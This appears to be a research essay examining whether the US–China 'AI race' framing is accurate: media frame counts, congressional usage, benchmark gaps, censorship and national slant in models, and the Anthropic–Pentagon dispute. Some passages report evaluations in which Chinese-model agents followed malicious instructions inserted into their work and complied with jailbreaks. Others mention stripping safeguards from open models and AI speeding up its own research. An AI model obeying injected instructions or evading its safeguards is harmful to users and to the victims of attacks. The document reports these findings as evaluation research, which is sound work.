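Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), two contractors working for CSET, tried to teach software to recognise the frame in *RheFrameDetect*. Examples from the instructions for their human coders show how hard it is to decide which sentences qualify. A sentence saying that the Chinese company iFlyTek often beats Facebook and IBM's Watson in speech-processing contests qualifies. A sentence about the trade war making China stronger doesn't, because it isn't about AI. A sentence about China outpacing other countries in 5G qualifies, although 5G is a standard for mobile networks.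 Describing a company as "under fire" doesn't qualify, because those words describe only one party.

They also print five passages in which the coders found the frame, none of them about a country. The passages describe Amazon being far ahead of everybody else, carmakers competing for engineers, a web developer growing its leadership in AI, cloud companies fighting over video services, and robots in a competition struggling to get out of their cars.

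The coders agreed on 97 per cent of articles and 87 per cent of paragraphs. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because only about 7 per cent of the paragraphs contained the frame, and two people who almost always answer "no" will almost always agree. If the 87 per cent covers all the paragraphs, two coders who each marked 7 per cent of them at random would agree about as often. The agreement on articles is clearly better than chance.

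A trained classifier is a program that learns from texts people have already marked, so in principle it can recognise wordings that nobody put on a list. On whole articles, about half the hits from Ghosh and Loustaunau's best classifiers were right (a precision of about 0.5), and the classifiers found about a quarter of the articles that people had marked (a recall of about 0.25). Another version had no wrong hits but found only one in a hundred of the marked articles.

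They did much better on single paragraphs, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.87, using a classifier that also learned which words the coders had highlighted. But the paragraph classifier runs only on articles that the article classifier has selected, so the whole system would still miss most uses of the frame. A word list is cruder, but anyone can read it and see why an article qualified.

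### The Georgetown baseline

The 2021 study by Imbrie and colleagues is still the best historical baseline. They started with 7.9 million English-language articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and searched those for four frames. The Competition frame presents AI as a race among governments or companies. Killer Robots is about weapons that choose their own targets, World Without Work is about machines replacing workers, and Economic Gold Rush is about AI creating great wealth.

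| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.4% | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 0.5% | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 0.5% | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 0.4% | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition accounts for nearly half of all uses. Its rule was stricter than the others in one respect, since most of the terms for the other frames could appear anywhere in an article that mentioned AI. But "battle" and "competition" are much more common words than "slaughterbots", a term on the Killer Robots list.

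More surprisingly, over 95 per cent of AI articles used none of the four frames. Many were financial reporting, advertised a product or mentioned AI only in passing.

The true figure is probably higher than 1.4 per cent. Imbrie and colleagues read 250 articles in which the search had found no frame, and judged that six of them, or 2.4 per cent, could be counted as misses. Applied to the roughly 122,000 such articles, that rate implies about 2,900 misses, almost as many as the 3,207 articles in which the search did find a frame. (With such a small sample, the number could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000.)

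Coding by hand, Ghosh and Loustaunau's coders found the Competition frame in 649 of 9,984 AI articles from the same news database, or 6.5 per cent, nearly five times the rate from the word search. The gap must exist partly because the search missed some wordings and partly because the coders included things like robot contests. Even by the hand count, more than nine in ten AI articles did not present AI as a race.

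The race frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off, but 43 per cent of all its uses came in 2020 because the number of AI articles had grown so fast. The 728 uses in 2020 made up 1.3 per cent of that year's AI articles, which implies a total of about 56,000, nearly half the AI articles from all nine years. The raw count alone would therefore give the false impression that the frame was taking over the news. Some of the growth in AI articles may only reflect changes in the database, since some outlets appear in it only in 2020.

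The 2015 peak came two years before China's AI plan, so the plan can't explain it. Coverage of autonomous weapons may be part of the explanation. Killer Robots also peaked in 2015 and was almost as common as Competition. Campaigners were pressing for a ban on autonomous weapons that year, and AI researchers warned against a military AI arms race in an open letter. Articles about the letter could easily have matched both sets of rules. Far fewer articles covered AI then, so a few dozen could also change the share a lot.

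Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign-policy publications hardened their language between 2012 and 2015 and that general news outlets then followed. The evidence is thin because it comes from comparing their results with an earlier CSET count that covered different outlets. The order of events alone also doesn't show that general reporters got the idea from specialists.

### Who was speaking

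Much of this news consists of press releases in which companies talk about themselves. Three distributors of these releases supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses of the Competition frame, or 30 per cent: PR Newswire (380), PRWeb (99) and Business Wire (30).

These three services also published 43 per cent of all the AI articles, however, so the frame was less common in press releases than in other articles, at about 0.9 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent. The same wires supplied 45 per cent of the uses of the optimistic Economic Gold Rush frame but only 8 per cent of the Killer Robots uses.

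A press release can match the Competition rules without concerning China, because "strategic advantage" is one of the search terms and a software company might promise that to its customers. Competition articles mentioned Google more often than any other organisation. Companies made up 56 per cent of the organisations mentioned, US government bodies 17 per cent and foreign governments 1.4 per cent. These figures understate the role of states, because "China" is a country and not an organisation. But Imbrie and colleagues say that the frame covers both business and geopolitical competition, and they suggest that future researchers separate the two. The share of the national-champion frame must therefore have been smaller than that of the race frame, whatever the race frame's true share was.

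Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, come closer to counting the national version. They compared how The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, an English-language paper in Hong Kong, portrayed Chinese and American competition for leadership in AI. They analysed 3,055 texts, partly by hand and partly with a word list and software that picks out the names of people, places and organisations. Picking out names makes it possible to tell an article about China and the United States from one about Google and Amazon. The study also includes The Washington Post, which the CSET baseline leaves out. But one newspaper represents a country's press poorly, especially in China's case, because Alibaba, one of the companies on Beijing's "national team" for AI, bought the South China Morning Post in 2016.

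Other researchers have selected articles about China instead of articles about AI. One team examined how The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal present China's rise in terms of competition and security, using 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology that the two papers published between 2016 and 2023. Since every article is about China, this corpus can show how American papers portray the country but not how often they mention it when covering AI.

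### Did Congress follow the public or the press?

If Congress picked up the image from voters or newspapers, members' attention to it should rise with theirs or soon after. Schiff tested this with 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He sorted them into three frames: economic innovation, ethics and geopolitical competition.

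The competition frame grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of Congress's AI tweets during those three years. Over the whole period, though, it was the least common of the three frames in Congress, with 187 tweets against 417 for innovation and 413 for ethics. Only 4 per cent of the public's tweets used it.

Schiff's first model predicts one group's weekly count from its own history and another group's count in the same week. When public tweeting about AI of any kind rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation, members of Congress posted 22 per cent more AI tweets than usual. For the competition frame the increase was 3.7 per cent, or 0.03 tweets a week on an average of 0.81, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. He found no significant result for competition in any of the six directions of influence among the three groups. His second model, which includes all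 three groups at once and tests for influence from the previous two weeks, didn't show the public leading Congress on competition either.

This is mild evidence that Congress got the image from somewhere else. Schiff suggests that legislators may look to military and foreign-policy experts on these questions. But with less than one tweet a week to analyze, he could easily have missed a real effect. The newspaper series is weaker still, because the word list marked more than two-thirds of the paper's AI articles as being about competition. His models also leave out the White House, think tanks and technology companies, which produced much of the most influential talk of an AI race.

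### Counts since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of news articles, or of congressional hearings and bills, for 2023 to 2026, and the recent counts measure other things. This is a serious gap because the period includes the boom after ChatGPT, the release of R1 and the AI Action Plan. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people talk about AI.

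*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) comes closest to counting the image in the news. It sorts 12,924 stories from North America, the Middle East, China and India by the lesson they convey. North American stories emphasised caution more than innovation or collaboration, and this pattern was strongly associated with the generally more negative tone of North American news. But the results don't measure how common the race frame is, because a warning that China is about to overtake America and a warning about unsafe chatbots could both count as cautionary.

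The largest count in legislatures covers 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model to find and sort the speeches about AI and work, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total even in 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55 per cent involved enabling or investing in AI and 22 per cent involved regulating or restricting it. Chueri and Törnberg classified competitiveness only as one of several kinds of opportunity, alongside productivity and better jobs, so politicians who want to beat China may be in the same category as those who want shorter hospital queues.

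In *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, Yilun Zhang (2026) counted 365 measures that referred to China among the 5,354 introduced in Congress between August and December 2025. That is 6.8 per cent, a higher share than in the first seven months of the year. Republicans sponsored 337 of the 365. But the count covers all kinds of China policy, from Taiwan to medicines, and a bill can mention China and AI without presenting AI as a race.

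Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked closely at six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and dismissed alternative approaches to governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Her study is useful evidence of how the argument is made in hearings, but she identified themes without measuring how often they came up.

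Researchers could do the missing count fairly easily with *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of congressional hearings that lets them follow language over time, by committee and by speaker, and link members' words to their party. They would still need coding rules that separate rivalry between states from rivalry between companies.

### Why frequency is not influence

Even a perfect count would not show whether the image changed any policy. If half of all congressional speeches about AI mentioned a race with China, legislators might have come to believe in the race, or they might have noticed that their opponents found the argument hard to reject. A count also gives every use the same weight, although one paragraph in a memo to the president may matter more than a thousand press releases.

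Recording why people used the frame shows who was trying to persuade, but not whether they succeeded. In its first study, which covered more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, CSET sorted the uses into explanation (describing the world), motivation (arguing for a change) and critique of the frame itself. Most were explanation, though the share of motivation and critique was growing. The Americans most often associated with motivation came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

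Members of Congress on opposite sides of the same dispute now use the image. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes Republicans citing the race to argue for less regulation and more coal power, while the Democrat Gregory Meeks cited it to attack the Trump administration for allowing some chip exports to China. A rising count of such mentions could accompany either looser or tighter export controls. Repetition may also weaken the argument. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, complained in January 2026 that talk of winning the race with China had become "commonplace", and worried that people kept saying it without a strategy.

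## Checking the image against how AI companies and models behave

If the national-champion image is accurate, a government that seems to act on it may be responding to the facts, and might have done the same if nobody had called an AI company a champion. If the image is wrong, any policy that depends on it needs an explanation other than the facts, such as a mistake, an interest or the influence of the image itself. Some of the image's four claims may be accurate and others not, so each is checked separately.

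Most of the good evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, so it is less useful for understanding earlier decisions. American officials restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. To judge that decision, we need to know what they could reasonably have believed at the time.

### Are states the contestants?

On the American side, AI looks mostly like a contest between companies. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. The American companies would have rivals even if China did no AI research. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

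Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are mostly competing for things other than AGI. They want to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chinese laboratories also work unusually hard on efficiency. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. The laboratories also store parameters as less precise numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run but can make it somewhat worse. Because the laboratories give many models away, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Officials are especially keen on robots, since China already makes the batteries, sensors and electric cars that share a supply chain with them. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

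American government tests suggest that the efficiency gains are real but fairly recent. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body at the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By the following spring, DeepSeek's new model cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Across the benchmarks, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

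But Chan also says that Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency largely because they lack chips and capital, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. Nobody knows what they would do with as many chips as OpenAI has. If American export controls are part of the reason China isn't sprinting towards AGI, an American official might reasonably still worry.

The Chinese state is certainly competing in some areas. Its 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, and Chan says its military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. He compares China's programme for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past the American-led controls. Robotics is a key target of a new national venture fund worth $138 billion.

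In their joint report of 20 November 2026 on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party make a stronger case that the Chinese state is involved. The two Republican chairmen write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They also cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The chairmen want action against these models, so their account of Beijing's motives deserves some caution, but their claims about ownership and funding are easier to verify.

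They also point to Chinese companies copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted this way. Chan takes the campaigns seriously but thinks they explain less of that progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the Chinese laboratories' papers. Either way, copying is weak evidence that the state, rather than the company, is competing, because a company short of chips has its own reasons to copy competitors without any instruction from Beijing.

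The first claim therefore holds up well for chips, military AI and influence over which models the rest of the world uses. It holds up worst for AGI, the race Americans talk about most, because the competitors are mainly companies and the Chinese government has not made reaching AGI a national priority.

### Is there a finishing line, or a lead that matters?

The best American models do lead the best Chinese ones, by about eight months according to CAISI's estimate from spring 2026. CAISI compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks using a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

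DeepSeek's model was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because the centre committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some unpublished ones. But CAISI isn't neutral. When it published its earlier DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

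Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that such a lead is worth having but would not bring a lasting victory. Unlike the race to the Moon, which ended with a landing, military AI is a steady accumulation of capabilities with no end point. To win permanently, they say, a country would have to use its temporary advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They think policymakers who want this should say so openly.

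Their other main argument is that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach could work on a large scale. Competitors then knew where to direct their efforts, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Knowledge also leaks in both directions. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

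They admit that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on computer chips. They explain that these technologies depend on industrial capacity, enormous investment and skills that people learn only by making the product. AI advances, by contrast, spread through papers, paid access to models and researchers changing jobs.

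This explains algorithms well, but AI also runs on chips, and the best chips come from those same lithography machines. Chan says American-led restrictions force Chinese chipmakers to use older equipment, which spoils more chips and raises costs. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype of the newer machine, though Chan expects a commercial version to take years. If computing power decides who has the best AI, a lasting lead in lithography could become a lasting lead in AI. Arbel and Tokson partly accept this, saying policymakers may be right to seek a sustainable lead through chips, data centres and electricity.

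The greater difficulty for them, as for Drexel, is AI that speeds up AI research, since a small lead could then grow quickly. They reply that the leader's advantage would last only if the returns were exponential, and that technologies normally show diminishing returns. They expect hardware and electricity to become the limits, and China may be ahead on electricity. They say that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has, but Chan's figures suggest that adding that much took about four years. They argue that the follower will catch up once its own systems start to improve themselves.

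New evidence on this appeared six months after their article. Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

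The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against expectations that returns will soon diminish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further, saying a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

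If the leader doubles its pace, measuring its lead in months of delay can hide a widening gap. Suppose the American leader starts eight months ahead and doubles its pace, while the Chinese follower continues at the old one. After a year, the follower will have reached a level that the leader passed ten months earlier, so the lag will have grown by only two months. But the follower would now need 20 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level, compared with eight at the start.

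The calculation is weakest in assuming that the follower's pace stays the same, which Arbel and Tokson deny. Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research, and can learn from whatever the leader releases. Anthropic appears to share the worry about leaks. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the company said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic has some know-how that its competitors don't yet have, and thinks that publishing it would help them.

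How much a lead matters also depends on what the two countries want to do to each other. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen asks how far the brief American monopoly on the atomic bomb is a guide to AI. He points out that being first mattered greatly in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany had built the bomb, but that it is less clear that coming second or third mattered so much in the Cold War. In his view, people who call AI a race assume both that AI will be a superweapon and that the United States and China are already fighting for survival.

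Nobody has identified a fixed finishing line, so that part of the claim fails. The idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive is more plausible than it was when Arbel and Tokson wrote, but it depends on how far AI can speed up its own development, which is still uncertain.

### Does one side's gain cost the other?

Chinese open-weight models are a good test of this because American companies use many of them. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company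 had paid any Chinese developer.

That looks like a gain for Airbnb and DoorDash at the expense of American AI companies that would have liked to sell them a model. The committees concede much of this, having found that companies choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that American developers offer no comparable open-weight alternative. The Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) call the inquiry politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are hardly impartial, but their warning about costs follows from the committees' findings.

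The chairmen think the loss comes later. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which rural American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

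The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps its copy whatever Beijing decides, though it may lose access to later versions. The committees acknowledged that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that users' data will reach China. But DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The chairmen add that engineers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it harder to trace than a radio on a mobile-phone mast.

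Hacking is a more serious concern, but it doesn't simply help one country and hurt another either. The chairmen cite an American developer's September 2026 report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars of computing. The chairmen also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, when the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The victims were in a third country, and criminals could use the same tools against Chinese banks.

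The third claim is therefore false as a general statement about AI. It is true of particular contests, such as selling models to a given customer, and probably of military advantage, where one country's improved ability to attack makes the other less safe.

### Do models serve their home state?

Censorship in Chinese models is the clearest evidence that AI companies and models behave like national champions. CAISI asks models politically sensitive questions and counts how many misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points their answers agree with. In its 2025 evaluation, three DeepSeek models agreed with four times as many of these talking points as four American models did. The absolute rates were lower than that ratio suggests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for one of the models, DeepSeek V3.1, as 5 per cent in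 English and 12 per cent in Chinese.

Language made an even bigger difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points, its answers in English with 7 per cent, and those in Spanish or Arabic with very few. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so one can't compare these scores directly with the earlier ones.) The pattern suggests that the developers were mainly trying to satisfy the authorities at home, since a state that wanted to use Kimi to persuade foreigners would want the slant in their languages.

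But some of the slant does appear in answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes an experiment in which researchers asked models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities elsewhere. Kimi switched to party messages in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question. An answer about another country's minorities that instead states China's official position would be poor propaganda, and looks more like a side effect of clumsy rules. It would still mislead someone who wanted to know about that country.

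Refusals are harder to interpret. A model may decline a political request because its developer fears the censor or is cautious about politics in general. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tries to separate these motives by measuring how much more often models refuse political requests than other requests. The gap was larger for Chinese models than for American ones, but not by enough to rule out chance. The study did find that refusals by Chinese models depend on the domestic political context, as one would expect from censorship.

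*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with information operations, similarly compares how often 19 models comply with requests involving harmless political claims and those involving claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on the claims about China. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with those claims (83 per cent) than with the harmless ones (70 per cent). Censorship partly explained the low compliance of two Chinese laboratories' models, and some of that censorship came from filters that the provider runs around the model. Someone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere would avoid those filters.

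#### Slant on both sides

American models have national leanings too. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) had four models rate identical economic and security policies that were randomly labelled as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave substantially lower scores to policies with Chinese or Russian support. DeepSeek largely didn't when asked only for a score, but it also marked them down sharply when asked for a short justification as well. In their justifications, the models often treated Western support as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of surveillance or other risks.

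A slant like this could come from the text a model learns from or from something its developer does later. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven open-weight models from seven laboratories, first after pre-training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and again after post-training, when developers shape its answers. The models chose between countries in paired scenarios, covering 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese. Post-training moved six of the seven models towards their developer's own country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved the most, from roughly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1.

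This is the best evidence that developers give models a national slant. It doesn't show that governments asked for one, since engineers and the people who rate a model's answers may prefer answers that sound right to them. The result, six out of seven, also comes from a small sample.

Other studies find that Chinese and American models are similar. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys about morals and values, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to act as a Chinese person, made only a small difference. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would change the balance of power. American and Chinese models leaned the same way on every type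 of request, although the researchers had expected the bias to follow the developer's country. Both groups of models were biased against the United States taking power from others, and slightly in favour of it gaining power when nobody else lost any.

The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Chinese law affects a model's answers about Uyghurs and the Communist Party, but it has apparently done little to change the general values that models learn from largely Western text. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) also found that models favour particular national accounts of disputed historical events, and that swapping the labels on the accounts could change the result. Which country a model appears to favour therefore depends on the question, the language and sometimes only on how the accounts are labelled.

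#### What survives in other companies' products

The censorship in Qwen may hardly matter for Airbnb's booking assistant, since guests are unlikely to ask it about Uyghurs, but it matters more when developers build a chatbot or a research tool on a Chinese model. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model answering that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), reports that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance. The outcome may depend on the method, since training a new model on another's answers differs from adjusting the original. For now, a buyer would have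 to test each product.

The American government also worries about security flaws, which are easy to confuse with loyalty to a state. In CAISI's tests, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that someone had inserted into their work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These flaws are good reasons to avoid the model for sensitive work, but they also make it a poor tool for Beijing, whose enemies could exploit them just as easily.

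Chinese models serve their state by repeating or protecting its positions on certain subjects, particularly in Chinese, but the evidence that they serve it more broadly is weak. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests would miss. That possibility is a reason to develop better tests, but it is not yet a finding about the models.

### Do companies obey?

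The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best case for studying what happens when an American champion and its government disagree. Anthropic's chief executive had called for democracies to stay ahead of China, and the company had loosened its terms to allow more national security work. But its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

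Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration calls the Department of War, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

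Anthropic challenged the decision in court, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, covered in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. It also points out that a federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three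 major cases since 2018.

Anthropic publicly turned down the US defence department over how the military could use its product, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American AI companies are simply agents of their government. The government then labelled Anthropic, a leading American developer, a security risk, a label one would expect it to reserve for a foreign adversary's supplier. Officials who saw Anthropic mainly as a champion against China would have had a strong reason to compromise.

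But Anthropic's independence had limits. The company was already supplying the military and objected to only two uses. It also lost the department's business by refusing, and other companies will have noticed. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models when the Commerce Department used export controls to make it do so. An American company can evidently refuse a contract term and fight about it in court, but it has much less choice when the law lets the government compel it.

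Chinese companies probably have less room to refuse. The committee chairmen write that the developers of the models Americans use increasingly "answer to Beijing", and they devote an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Chinese developers comply with censorship rules, and state shareholders give the government another way to influence them. This doesn't show that the state makes every commercial decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba had ordinary business reasons to give models away, since free models attract developers who might otherwise use American ones. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access, which suggests that it may not be content with the companies' current choices.

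## Testing the image on voters and legislators

Comparing the image with the facts can't show whether it changes anyone's mind, because a story's power to persuade doesn't depend only on its accuracy. A poll can't settle this either. If people who see AI as a race with China also want lighter regulation, talk of a race may have persuaded them, or they may have already disliked regulation and distrusted China for other reasons.

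A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning the texts people read. The groups will on average be alike in party, age and everything else, so any difference in their answers that is too big to be chance must come from the texts.

These experiments have important limits. Participants usually read one short text and answer a minute later, whereas a senator may have heard about the race with China for years. They hear no opposing argument, and a message that works under those conditions may fail once people hear the other side. Participants also don't decide anything, so they can favour a bigger military budget without having to find the money. People in the group that reads nothing about a race have often read about it elsewhere, in which case the experiment measures only the effect of hearing about it once more.

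### The arms-race experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most relevant experiment in 2018, on a YouGov sample of 2,000 American adults. GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford, published the results in January 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a larger survey. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*, which made it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

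Every participant first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning. The United States and China, the prompt continued, were investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and command systems. A control group read nothing else. Each of the other three groups read one more text, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

- In the nationalist message, some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, and to work with American tech companies, particularly on military systems. A quotation from a leaked National Security Council memo compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
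- The war-risk message was a warning that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they didn't understand, and that an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's remark about World War Three.
- The common-humanity message repeated that warning word for word but ended with Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and also thought that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

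All four groups then rated two statements from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (+2). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Group | Agree: more military AI | Disagree | Agree: cooperate with China | Disagree |
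|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist message | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War-risk message | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common-humanity message | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist message made no detectable difference. People who read it were slightly less keen than the control group on both military AI and cooperation, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. The common-humanity message didn't change much either. Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, which GovAI reports as a 27 per cent decrease in agreement with military investment.

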